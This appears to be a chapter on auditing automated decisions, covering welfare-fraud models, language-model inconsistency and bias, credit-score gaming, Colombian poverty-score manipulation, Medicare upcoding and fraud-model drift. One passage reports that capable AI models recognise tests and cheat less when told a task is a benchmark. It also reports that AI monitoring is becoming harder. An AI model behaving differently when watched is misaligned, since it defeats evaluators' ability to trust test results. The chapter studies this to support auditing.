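*Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED, reports an unusually full audit of a government model. The journalists obtained the software that the Dutch city of Rotterdam had used to choose welfare recipients for fraud investigations, along with the data behind it. The model gave each of roughly 30,000 recipients a risk score based on 315 facts about them.

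The journalists had the model, so they could change one fact about a person and recalculate her score, as Kleinberg and colleagues recommend. They found that being female, being young, having children and speaking poor Dutch could all raise it. The size of each effect depended on the rest of the person's file, because the model combined 500 decision trees, each a branching series of questions. One such comparison would have revealed little about how the model scored women in general, so the journalists had to run many.

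The journalists also found a fault that no comparison between groups would have exposed. The model recorded only whether caseworkers had written a comment about a recipient, so praise counted the same as suspicion. Experts the journalists consulted thought the model's predictions were little better than guesses.

Welfare recipients could have discovered almost none of this themselves, since they couldn't submit invented cases to the model. Publishing the details didn't help them avoid an investigation either, because Rotterdam had stopped using the model in 2021. An auditor of a model still in use would have to consider whether publishing the details would help people avoid investigation, though people can't easily fake their age or how many children they have.

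### Language models that change their answers

The health-care algorithm and the Rotterdam model each calculated a score from a fixed list of facts. An employer can now give a whole résumé to a language model and ask whether to interview the applicant. Even if the employer uses the same model for every applicant, the decisions may be inconsistent.

A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is, then normally picks at random among the likely ones. An operator can turn the randomness off so that the model always picks the most likely word, but its answers may still vary. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the company Thinking Machines sent one open model the same request 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. The server handled requests in batches, and the size of a batch slightly changed how the computer rounded its sums, which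 was occasionally enough to change a word. After the company rewrote the calculations to remove this effect, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly. These were long answers to an open question, and a yes or no would vary less, except in borderline cases.

The wording of a prompt can matter more than repeating it. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) gave language models real mortgage applications with the applicant's race assigned at random. With one leading model of the time, Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than White applicants to have the same chance of approval. Telling the model to use no bias almost eliminated the gap.

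In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that such instructions were less reliable in hiring. The instructions kept bias low in simple tests, but interview rates differed by up to 12 percent between groups when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and a demand to be highly selective. The models favoured women over men and Black applicants over White ones, the reverse of the racial gap that Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers. An audit of a language model therefore applies only to the instructions tested, and an auditor needs the employer's exact wording to learn how the model treats applicants.

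Updating a model can also change its answers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. It was right 84 percent of the time in March 2023 and 51 percent in June. The result shows why an auditor should record the version she tested and repeat the audit after an update, though identifying primes is a different task from judging loans.

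An inconsistent model takes longer to audit than a consistent one, but it is still easier to audit than a person. Suppose a language model invites an applicant to interview 70 percent of the time under one name and 60 percent under another. As with loan officers, a single pair of applications proves little, and the auditor needs to submit the résumé about 350 times under each name for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. She can do this in an afternoon if the model doesn't remember earlier requests, whereas a recruiter would become suspicious on seeing the second copy.

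Inconsistency also doesn't protect the policy from gaming. If a model approves a weak loan application 30 percent of the time, an applicant who submits it five times has an 83 percent chance of at least one approval. The lender can prevent this by storing its first decision and returning it whenever the same application comes back, but this is harder if the applicant rewords her application each time.

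### Better behaviour during a test

An audit can also fail because a policy treats test cases differently from real ones. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars to detect official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars used their full pollution controls only during a test, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the difference by measuring emissions with portable equipment while driving the cars.

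The software responded consistently to the same signals, so official testers could have repeated their test a thousand times and got the same clean result. The study of the health-care algorithm was much less vulnerable to this kind of deception, because it used scores the hospital had already produced for real patients, and the researchers didn't contact the manufacturer until they had finished.

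Volkswagen's engineers designed their software to behave differently under test, but a language model may do so without anyone having planned it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema notes that the most capable recent models have become better at recognising when they are being tested, and argues that developers should report how much this awareness changes a model's behaviour, as well as how often it arises. In a small and tentative experiment, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice found that one such model cheated less on a task after reading that the task was part of a benchmark. Auditors could also watch models in ordinary use, but the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening.

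A lender's auditor could measure how much labelling applications as a test changes a model's loan decisions. She could resubmit real applications from the lender's logs, openly labelled as a test, and count how many decisions change. She would also need to resubmit some without the label, because a language model may change a few of its answers anyway.

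## Credit scoring: what lending records show

A lender's logs can reveal people testing its policy. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, obtained logs from a major European bank that decided on consumer loans by formula. Loan officers entered information about each applicant, and the system returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). The rating combined an outside credit score, personal details such as age, the customer's history with the bank, and a financial score based on income, expenses, assets and debts. The system rejected any application rated worse than the cutoff. The loan officer couldn't overrule a rejection, but she could change the information she had entered and request a new rating.

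Berg and colleagues call each request for a rating a scoring trial. Between May 2008 and June 2010, officers ran 442,255 trials for 242,011 applications. Their bonuses, which could reach 25 percent of their salary, depended on the volume and terms of their loans but not on whether customers repaid. Getting a loan approved earned an officer about 20 times as much as improving the rating of an approved loan by one step.

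In January 2009, the bank responded to the financial crisis by tightening the cutoff from 14 to 11 but left the officers' sales targets unchanged. The table shows the average number of trials for applications whose first rating just met the cutoff and for those that missed it by one step.

| Period | Cutoff | First rating at the cutoff | First rating one step worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to December 2008 | 14 | 2.09 | 3.23 |
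| January 2009 to June 2010 | 11 | 1.93 | 2.76 |

When the cutoff changed, the jump in trials moved with it. Applications with a first rating of 12 passed under the old cutoff but failed under the new one, and officers ran 0.83 more trials per application on them after the change. For ratings that passed under both cutoffs, the number of trials hardly changed. This pattern is hard to explain by anything other than the cutoff.

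One loan officer's attempts in May 2009 show how the retries worked. She entered an application for a €4,000 loan from a customer who had €23,000 in debts and a net monthly income of €1,900. The rating was 12, so the system rejected it. She raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which changed the rating to 11. Then she withdrew the application and tried again with debts of €19,000, but that failed. She changed the debts back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

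Across all loans, about 1.6 more trials (one standard deviation) went with a default rate 10 to 15 percent higher. Berg and colleagues reasoned that extra trials shouldn't make default more likely if officers were only correcting honest mistakes. Among loans approved with a rating of exactly 11 under the new cutoff, 10.11 percent of those with more than two trials defaulted within a year, compared with 7.83 percent of those with one or two. There was no such gap at a rating of 9, which was safely inside the cutoff. Defaults were also more common when officers had made their changes quickly or had lowered the customer's recorded debts and costs.

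The published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), concludes that manipulation was widespread among officers and reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Officers who were performing poorly manipulated more towards the end of the year.

The bank's consistency made this gaming worthwhile, since a debt of €10,000 that had been accepted once would be accepted again. It also made the gaming easy to study, because the log recorded which changes had improved a rating. The improvements came from the financial score rather than the parts of the rating that officers would have found harder to alter.

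The bank's official systems kept only the last trial. Only one risk-management system stored every trial, but most officers didn't know about it and the risk managers rarely used it. An auditor who saw only the official records would have found that every approved loan met the cutoff. The bank checked documents for a random sample of loans, but if an officer left out a debt, there was no document to check.

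The study has no comparison group of officers who could use their own judgement, so it doesn't show that the formula led to more bad loans than discretion would have. The bonuses were also part of the cause. The log is strong evidence about the officers as a group but weak evidence against any one loan, since about 90 percent of the heavily retried loans at the cutoff didn't default in their first year.

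### Home buyers who have just crossed a cutoff

Borrowers can change their borrowing before they apply for a loan, though they can't edit their own credit files. In *Credit Score Doctors*, Hu, Huang and Simonov (2020) studied Americans who bought their first home between 2000 and 2012, using a 5 percent random sample of people with credit records. They divided credit scores into bins at 620 and 680 and looked for people who had recently moved up a bin.

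Someone who had crossed into a higher bin in the past year was 2.22 percentage points more likely to buy a home. These buyers then fell behind on their debts more often than buyers who had been in the same bin all along. In the subprime bin (550 to 619), the delinquency rate one year after purchase was 32.6 percent for those who had crossed and 24.4 percent for those who hadn't. After four years, the rates were 58.0 and 48.7 percent. The relative gap was wider in the prime bin (680 to 739), at around 66 percent.

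A score that has just risen may partly reflect luck and later fall back. Hu and colleagues tested this by controlling for the size of the rise, and the gap remained. A larger rise went with more delinquency among people who had crossed a cutoff, but less among people who had stayed in their bin. If every rise were luck, crossing a cutoff shouldn't matter in this way. The gap was also larger where house prices had been rising quickly and people had more reason to buy quickly. Borrowers in those places more often did things that raise a score without making them safer to lend to.

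Hu and colleagues don't fully settle whether buyers pushed up their scores or waited for a lucky rise before applying. They doubt that many people waited, because for most of the period borrowers couldn't easily watch their scores. That argument wouldn't apply today, when borrowers can often check their scores at any time. Borrowers could also get professional help raising their scores. One of the three researchers recalls that, when he was new to the US, he took out loans at his estate agent's request and raised his score by more than 140 points.

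They advise lenders to consider how a score has changed recently as well as its latest value. A lender could then reward someone who has paid off old debts and be more careful with someone whose borrowing changed oddly just before applying. They roughly estimate that borrowers who belong in a score range pay an extra 0.24 to 0.38 percentage points of interest a year because of borrowers placed there who don't belong, or $7,100 to $11,200 over the life of a $100,000 mortgage.

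### The jump in defaults at 620

Lenders may also behave differently on either side of a cutoff. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from American lenders, long advised against lending to people with FICO scores below 620. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007) examined more than a million home loans from 2001 to 2006 that lenders had sold to private investors. Among loans with little paperwork, more than twice as many had scores just above 620 as just below. The loans just above 620 had a default rate within two years about 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than those just below, although their higher scores should have made them very slightly safer. The average default rate was 5 percent.

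Keys and colleagues blame lax screening. Investors bought loans above 620 more readily, so a lender had less reason to find out what the score left out, such as whether the borrower's job was secure. For loans with full paperwork, which depended less on the lender's own enquiries, the researchers found a similar jump in the number of loans at a cutoff of 600 but no significant difference in defaults. The jumps at 620 shrank when laws in New Jersey and Georgia made risky loans harder to sell, and returned soon after the laws were gone.

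In *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, Bubb and Kaufman (2009) argue that a careful lender would produce the same jump even if it kept all its loans. Suppose that checking an applicant costs $5 for every $100 she wants to borrow and catches half of those who would default, and that defaulters repay nothing. At a score where 10 percent of applicants would default, checking prevents an average loss of $5 per $100 requested, which just covers its cost. The lender should therefore check everyone below that score and nobody above it. Just above the cutoff, 10 percent of borrowers default. Just below it, the lender turns away 5 of every 100 applicants, and 5 of the remaining 95 default, or 5.3 percent.

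Their data covered nearly 60 percent of active US home mortgages. Defaults jumped at a credit score of 620, but the share of loans that lenders sold did not jump there in the main sample, which consisted of loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could buy. Lenders that sold few of their loans relied on the cutoff at least as much as the others. Lenders estimated for Hu and colleagues that reviewing a loan by hand takes two working days, compared with 60 to 90 minutes using Fannie Mae's software, which makes the fixed cost plausible.

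If Keys and colleagues are right, a uniform cutoff can do harm even if no applicant games it, because lenders stop making other checks once a score is good enough for the loan's buyer. Making lenders bear part of the losses would then help. If Bubb and Kaufman are right, the jump reflects a sensible rule, and forcing lenders to check everyone would cost more than it saved. An auditor who found the jump would also need to know which applicants the lender investigated and which loans it expected to sell to tell which explanation was right.

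On either account, applicants just above 620 get less scrutiny than those just below, so applicants with something to hide have more to gain from getting above 620. Keys and colleagues doubt that borrowers took advantage of this. They cite Fair Isaac's view that improving a score takes three to six months, and note that the jump in defaults returned quickly after the laws changed. But Hu and colleagues cite a Fair Isaac scientist who said it could take as little as a month to improve a score.

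### Debtors who report less income

Gaming doesn't always lead to more defaults. In Canada, people who can't pay their debts can offer their creditors a repayment plan, and if they complete it, they no longer owe the rest. How much they repay depends on their surplus income, which is roughly what they earn minus permitted expenses. *Debtor income manipulation in consumer credit contracts* (Mikhed, Raina and colleagues, 2024) studies a 2009 reform that put a cutoff at a surplus of $200 a month, so someone who reported $200 instead of $199 had to pay about $1,200 more over the life of the plan.

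True incomes wouldn't normally cluster just below the $200 cutoff, so an unusual number of debtors there suggests that some adjusted their figures. Mikhed and colleagues estimate that debtors who did so accounted for 7.9 percent of the filings just below the cutoff after the reform. Each such filing cost creditors between 12 and 36 percent of what they would have received. Creditors didn't reject suspicious plans more often overall, but they did when the debtor reported a low income and had valuable assets or a lot of home equity.

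The debtors who manipulated their incomes were less likely to default on their plans, probably because they had money they hadn't reported. They would have had no such reserve if they had really cut their earnings, for instance by working fewer hours. An auditor who looked for gaming only in the default rates, as at the European bank, would have thought these debtors were the most reliable. The auditor could tell from the pile-up of debtors below the cutoff that some had manipulated their incomes, but not which ones.

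### What the public can learn about a credit score

Borrowers know less about credit scores than Canadian debtors know about the $200 rule, because neither FICO nor its main rival, VantageScore, publishes the formula that turns a credit file into a number. FICO does publish the broad weights of its categories, and a US law from 2010 requires lenders to show borrowers their score if they used it to refuse a loan or set its price. Keys and colleagues write that FICO's score ranks people by their chance of a bad credit event, from one missed payment to bankruptcy, in the next two years. It uses their borrowing records but not their income or assets. The three big credit bureaus created VantageScore.

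Researchers can still test the scores against borrowers' repayment records. In July 2024, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released VantageScore 4.0 scores for tens of millions of past loans, according to *Credit Scores*, a page from their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency. In July 2026 they added more, along with scores from a newer FICO model, FICO 10T. Researchers can match the VantageScore numbers to public records of how each loan performed and calculate how often borrowers with a given score defaulted.

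This kind of disclosure helps auditors much more than it helps anyone game the scores. The loan records describe the mortgage and its repayment, but not the individual entries in the borrower's credit file, so they don't show which entries to change. Like other lending data, they leave out people whom lenders refused, in this case under the old FICO score.

### Letting lenders choose the score

For decades, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accepted only one model, now known as Classic FICO. In July 2025, FHFA announced that lenders would be able to use VantageScore 4.0 instead. Since September 2026, every approved lender has been able to choose between the two models for each loan, but must use the same one for all the borrowers on that loan.

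The choice of scoring model affects the price of a loan. Bolivar (2026), in *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*, reports that lenders previously had to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before looking up the fee. Since October 2026, the same score has carried the same fee under either model. But the two models can give the same person very different scores. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage said the lender had seen borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708.

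FICO objected in its *Statement on FHFA's Interim Lender Choice Policy, announced Tuesday July 15th* that the policy would bring back gaming and adverse selection, in which the buyer of a loan takes on more risk than the price reflects. VantageScore replied in *Mortgage Credit Score Competition vs. the Myth of "Credit Score Gaming"* (2026) that scoring a borrower with a different model doesn't make her more likely to default. Hollier and Ivey (2026) report in *Short Takes* that FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, also dismissed the concern about adverse selection. FICO and VantageScore both have a lot of business at stake.

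VantageScore is right about the individual borrower, but that doesn't answer the objection. Suppose a borrower's correct score is 680, and each model is equally likely to be 20 points too high or too low, independently of the other. Each model is right on average, but the higher of the two scores is 700 three times out of four and 660 the rest of the time, for an average of 690. The rules allow a lender to always submit the higher score, but doing so has the same effect as gaming, because it makes borrowers look 10 points better, on average, than they are.

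In a 2025 paper for the consulting firm Milliman, *"Lender choice" introduces a bias to default rates for mortgage underwriting*, Glowacki, Huff and Ludden estimated the effect using 45 million past loans that had both scores. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower ever fell 90 days behind. The table shows what the default rate in several score bands would have been if lenders had used only one model, or always the higher score.

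| Score | Classic FICO | VantageScore 4.0 | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640–659 | 11.3% | 10.8% | 14.7% |
| 680–699 | 7.1% | 7.1% | 9.5% |
| 720–739 | 4.2% | 4.1% | 5.2% |
| 780–850 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| All loans | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

The overall default rate stays the same because the loans are the same, but the rate in most bands rises by about 30 percent when lenders pick the higher score for each loan. In the band from 680 to 699, about 1.8 million loans move to higher bands, and only 5.5 percent of those defaulted. About 625,000 move in from below, and 9.3 percent of those defaulted. The increase comes from choosing loan by loan rather than from VantageScore itself, because if every lender had switched to VantageScore, the rates below 760 would have been close to those under Classic FICO.

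Glowacki and colleagues assume that lenders always pick the higher score, but they didn't observe any lender doing so. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could also raise their fees to offset an average bias. That would work less well if only some lenders picked the higher score, because a 700 from those lenders would then mean more risk than a 700 from others, and borrowers at the more scrupulous lenders would pay higher fees because of it.

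Lenders have moved quickly to VantageScore since the fees changed. By the company's own figures, reported in Rodriguez (2026), *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*, its share of securitized mortgages rose from 5 percent in September 2026 to more than 20 percent in October. Lenders may be picking the higher score for each loan, but they may also be switching to save on FICO's prices. Bolivar reports that Rocket Mortgage is making VantageScore its preferred model for eligible direct-to-consumer loans, and a lender that used one model for everyone would not be choosing between scores. To find out, an auditor would need both scores for every loan, including the one the lender didn't submit.

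FHFA's original 2022 plan would have provided them, since it required lenders to deliver both a FICO 10T score and a VantageScore with each loan. Under the current timetable, lenders will still have a choice. Rodriguez reports that FHFA aims for full adoption of FICO 10T by September 2028, and Baynes (2026), in *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement*, describes a tentative plan to retire Classic FICO that year.

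### Gaming, improvement and selection

The default rate among borrowers whose scores recently rose does not, alone, show how many of them gamed the score. Suppose that 30 percent of borrowers who stay at a score of 600 default, 20 percent of those who stay at 640 default, and 25 percent of those who recently rose from 600 to 640 default. Perhaps half of the borrowers whose scores rose gamed the score and half improved. Perhaps nobody did either, and their scores rose partly by luck, so they applied for loans while less lucky people waited. Or perhaps they all improved, but the lender checked people above its cutoff less carefully and approved some who were hiding other problems.

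Researchers can better tell whether people are responding to a rule when the rule changes. The European bank moved its cutoff and Canada introduced a new one, and in both cases behaviour changed at the new cutoff, which is good evidence that people were responding to it. Comparisons between places are weaker evidence because the places may differ in other ways. Buyers in towns with fast-rising house prices may have more reason to game their scores, as Hu and colleagues suppose, but those towns may also attract people who take more risks with money.

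A lender could distinguish improvement, gaming and selection by telling a random half of its potential customers where the cutoff is, then following everyone in both halves, including people who never apply. If the informed half paid all their debts more reliably than the other half, they improved. If their scores rose but they paid no more reliably, they gamed the score. If neither their scores nor their payments changed, but more of them applied just after a chance rise in their scores, the difference came from selection. Ordinary lending records can't support this comparison because they cover mainly people who applied.

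## Fraud, tax and benefits: what happens when the rule becomes known

Most people apply for only a few mortgages in their lives. A professional fraudster may submit hundreds of payments or claims, expecting most to fail, because each refusal helps show what the policy rejects. A lender also eventually finds out whether its borrowers repaid, whereas a bank or agency looking for fraud learns the truth late and in only some cases.

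The kind of fraud determines which cases stay unknown. Cardholders complain about purchases they didn't make, so a bank hears about much of the card fraud it missed. But if the bank blocks a payment, it usually can't tell whether the payment was honest. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) describes this gap at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Tax and benefits agencies, by contrast, discover their mistake when they investigate an honest person, but nobody complains about a false claim the agency never checked.

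Suppose that 1,000 benefit claimants hide income and another 1,000 hide a partner who lives with them. The agency's model flags only signs of hidden income, and investigators catch 300 people hiding it. A new model trained on those results has no examples of hidden partners, so claimants can go on hiding partners safely, however many do it. Some agencies also check claimants at random, partly for this reason.

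Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) explain that card-fraud investigators have time to check only a few alerts, and that banks learn whether most other payments were fraudulent several days later, once customers have had a chance to report fraud. In *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) at Mastercard put the delay at one to six months and warn that a model can get worse during this time without anyone noticing.

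### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s, Colombia began using a poverty score to decide who could get subsidised health insurance. Interviewers asked each family about two dozen questions about its housing, utilities, education, income and members. A computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, and urban families with 47 or less were eligible. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the program, but municipalities ran the interviews and entered the answers.

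Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people in urban areas from 1994 to 2003. The eligibility cutoff, a score of 47, was known, but municipal officials received the scoring formula only after July 1997, in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far more families scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and the difference grew over time.

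Economists use the term "bunching" for such pile-ups, including that of the Canadian debtors below $200. Honest scores should fall about equally on either side of 47, so if 14,000 families are just below and 6,000 just above, someone has probably moved about 4,000 of them from above 47 to below it. Camacho and Conover worked through all of the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and confirmed that the formula didn't produce the jump by itself. They also found no jump at 47 when they applied the formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to lie.

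They then recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. Nearly all matched the recorded scores, so whoever cheated had mostly changed the answers rather than the scores. About 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers to others interviewed in the same municipality and month, and 97 percent of them scored below 47, compared with about half of those in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but their recorded schooling, earnings and possessions were identical, and all scored 31.

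In the published version, Camacho and Conover (2011) call this corruption and report that the jump was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. In the draft, that link appears only in the six months before an election, which suggests that politicians were trading eligibility for votes. Before local politicians had the formula, they conducted extra interviews ahead of elections instead. Many people at the time thought an interview was enough to qualify.

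Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, a third of the number who should have been eligible. The cost was about 7 percent of the health and social security budget. They call this a "back of the envelope" calculation, and it relies on the surveys to estimate what the scores would have been without cheating. Some of the three million may have been in real need, in which case the money spent on them wasn't wasted.

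The formula made cheating easier, but as at the European bank, it also helped the researchers detect it, because every municipality used the same formula and kept the answers. If each mayor had chosen beneficiaries by judgement, there would have been no cutoff for families to bunch below, and favouritism would have been harder to prove.

### Paying insurers by diagnosis

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, lets enrollees choose a private plan. For each member, it pays the insurer a standard amount multiplied by a risk score. The score is the sum of published weights for the member's age, sex and recorded diagnoses. If the standard amount is $12,000 a year and a diagnosis adds 0.3 to the score, recording that diagnosis earns the insurer an extra $3,600 a year. In traditional Medicare, most payments to doctors don't depend on diagnoses in this way,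 so doctors have less reason to record every one.

The economists Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton studied upcoding, which means recording more diagnoses, or more serious ones, to raise the payment. They used the fact that a county's average risk score shouldn't change just because people switch from traditional Medicare to private plans. Suppose the average score is 1.00 under traditional Medicare, and private plans score the same people 10 percent higher. If the private plans' share of members rises from 20 to 40 percent, the county's average rises from 1.02 to 1.04. UT Austin's *Upcoding Inflates Medicare Costs in Excess of $2 Billion* (2015) reports that they found scores inflated by 6 to 16 percent, depending on the plan. Scores were most inflated at the insurers most closely integrated with doctors, such as doctor-owned ones.

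More recent estimates of the cost are much higher. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, projects in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that people in private plans will have scores about 10 percent higher in 2026 than similar people in traditional Medicare. Medicare reduces all the plans' scores by 5.9 percent to correct for this, which leaves them about 4 percent too high, at a cost of $22 billion.

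Some of this is fraud, but insurers also document real illnesses more thoroughly than doctors in traditional Medicare do, and MedPAC says the available data often can't separate the causes. Even a true diagnosis can lead to an overpayment, because Medicare calculates each weight from the costs of patients in traditional Medicare, whose doctors leave some illnesses out. When an insurer records everything, its members look sicker than they are.

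The correction cuts every insurer's scores by 5.9 percent, but some insurers inflate their scores much more than others. An insurer that inflates its scores by 2 percent still gets about 4 percent too little, and one that inflates them by 20 percent gets about 13 percent too much. MedPAC found that 16 percent of members in 2024 were in plans that inflated scores by less than the correction, while eight insurers had scores more than 20 percent above traditional Medicare's. The insurers that record the most diagnoses can then use the extra money to offer better benefits and attract more members.

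Geruso advised giving less weight to the diagnoses that are easiest to manipulate, the same principle as the robust rules in Kenya. Medicare has since phased in a revised formula designed to reduce the effect of differences in how diagnoses are recorded. MedPAC estimates that it narrowed the gap by 2.9 percentage points in each of the three years from 2024 to 2026. Medicare reduced gaming even though the new weights are public.

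The size of the remaining gap is disputed. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for an advocacy group that supports the private plans, cites an analysis by officials at the agency that runs Medicare, which put the gap at only 1.5 to 2 percent.

### How quickly payment-fraud models lose accuracy

Banks and card networks don't publish their fraud models, but fraudsters can learn about them from which payments go through. Outsiders have few measurements of how fast this makes the models less accurate. *TREASURE* (2025), a paper about a Visa model, withholds its detection figures as too sensitive and compares the model only with the company's existing system.

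Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, trained a model on the earliest 60 percent of a public set of card transactions and tested it on the rest in four consecutive periods. The model flagged unusual payments and was trained without labels showing which were fraudulent. Its F1 score, which combines the share of fraud it caught with the share of its alerts that were correct, fell from 0.27 in the first test period to 0.20 in the last. Models trained on the later periods did somewhat better, but they also became less accurate over time.

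Fraudsters may not be to blame for the whole decline, because Ozechi found no sign that the relationship between the features and fraud had changed. A different model, trained on examples of known fraud, lost no significant accuracy. The mix of payments had shifted, and fraud had fallen from 4.32 to 3.75 percent of payments. A lower fraud rate can reduce F1 even if a model works as well as before. A fall in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of gaming unless someone also checks what changed.

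Tan and colleagues have better evidence of an attack that a model hadn't learned to recognise. They tested models on 16,140 Coinbase transactions from nine weeks, 813 of them fraudulent. Regular retraining raised the share of fraud caught by an average of 4.1 percentage points over a static model, which was never updated. In the eighth week, a coordinated attack accounted for 206 of the 235 frauds, and both the retrained and static models missed much of it. The retrained model caught 9.2 points more of that attack than the static model, and a language model that checked each payment against the user's recent history caught 38.4 points more.

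The signs of the attack were therefore visible at the time, but the model was retrained without any confirmed examples of it. The test assumed a delay of about two weeks before outcomes became known, and Mastercard's researchers describe much longer delays. This fits the argument in the Philadelphia Fed's *AI-Enabled Fraud Is on the Rise* that slow responses have become a bigger weakness than inaccurate models. But this was one attack on one company, and neither test gives a steady rate at which fraud models go out of date. A model may work nearly as well as before for weeks and then miss most of a sudden attack.

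Frequent updates also make auditing harder, partly because explanations go out of date. Ozechi found that explanations of an old model's decisions described the retrained model less faithfully than new explanations did.

Some public rules remain effective for years. European law requires banks to use strong customer authentication, which means that a payer must prove her identity in two ways, for example with a password and her phone. A fraudster who knows this rule still needs the victim's phone. The European Central Bank's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) finds that authentication still works against the kinds of fraud it was designed to stop. Fraudsters have adapted by manipulating people into making payments themselves. The value of payment fraud rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, but its share of all payments stayed at around 0.002 percent.

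### Secret formulas for choosing whom to investigate

Governments often say that publishing how they select people for investigation would help cheats. Cofone and Strandburg observe that governments rarely explain why the harm from gaming would outweigh the benefits of disclosure.

US law gives special protection from disclosure to DIF, the formula the tax agency uses to select returns for audit. In the 1970s, Susan and Philip Long used freedom of information law to demand data from the audits used to develop the formula, and in 1979 a federal appeals court ruled largely in their favour. Congress responded in 1981 with a law that lets the agency withhold its selection standards, and the data used to set them, if disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement.

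Researchers have still found a racial disparity in the agency's audits, without publishing anything that would help people avoid an audit. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues used confidential tax records to estimate that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Most of the gap came from audits of people who claimed a tax credit for low-paid workers, and the agency selects these claimants largely with software other than DIF. There seems to be no public evidence that taxpayers have worked out DIF and gamed it, though outsiders would find such gaming hard to recognise without knowing the formula.

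In the Netherlands, a system called SyRI combined records from several government bodies to look for benefit, tax and labour-law fraud. The government published the categories of data that SyRI could use, but withheld the risk model and its indicators because people might change their behaviour in response. On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges could not check the government's description of the system, or rule out that it discriminated against people in the poor neighbourhoods where officials used it.

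The government stopped using SyRI and didn't appeal. The ruling didn't force it to publish the indicators, so there was no disclosed version to game. Secrecy may also have hidden how little the system achieved. The newspaper *de Volkskrant* had reported in 2019 that SyRI's completed projects had uncovered no new fraud. The journalists who audited Rotterdam's model could show how weak its predictions were because they had the model.

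The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to flag suspicious requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. It has refused to release details of its fraud models, saying the information could help fraudsters. In December 2024, *The Guardian* reported on an internal assessment obtained by the legal charity Public Law Project. The department had found statistically significant disparities in who the model selected, by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The released version didn't show which ages or nationalities were affected.

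Those details seem of little use to an ordinary claimant, who can't change her age. The department's argument is stronger for organised fraud, because a group using stolen identities could choose the ones the model is least likely to flag. But this supports withholding some details from the public, not from an independent auditor. No public evidence shows that anyone gamed the model after the 2024 disclosure.

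### France publishes its code

The French family-benefits agency, Cnaf, has come closest to testing what happens when a government publishes a model of this kind. For more than a decade, it has given benefit recipients risk scores to help local offices decide whom to check. Cnaf released the code for versions it had used until 2018, but refused to release the version it was still using. In 2023, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net reported, based on the old code, that a person's score rose if they had a low income, were unemployed, received minimum-income support, or worked while receiving a disability allowance.

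In October 2024, 15 organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to overturn Cnaf's refusal to abandon the scoring. In a later brief, La Quadrature du Net and the other claimants argue that targeting single-parent families is direct sex discrimination. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), the French ombudsman told the court in October 2025 that the algorithm was seriously discriminatory. Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), a statement from a lawyers' union in the case, says that Cnaf had also acknowledged discriminatory effects in an internal 2025 study.

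On 15 January 2026, Cnaf published the source code of a new model that it had begun using that month. Cnaf (2026) says the model should help to find people who receive too little as well as people who receive too much. But La Quadrature du Net (2026) told the court in February that it still hadn't received the 2018 model, which Cnaf was using when the dispute began. It therefore couldn't see which variables that model used or how much weight each one had. The risk of gaming is a poor reason to withhold a retired model, unless its replacement works in much the same way.

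Nobody appears to have documented gaming after either release. The old versions were already out of use when they were published, so only the 2026 release, which is less than a year old, can show the effect of disclosing a current model. People who studied the code still couldn't be sure of avoiding a check, because local offices also investigate inconsistent records and reports from third parties, according to Cnaf. Some ways of lowering the score would also cost claimants money. If a low income raises the score, for example, declaring more income would lower it, but the claimant would usually lose benefits.

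### Who supplies the facts

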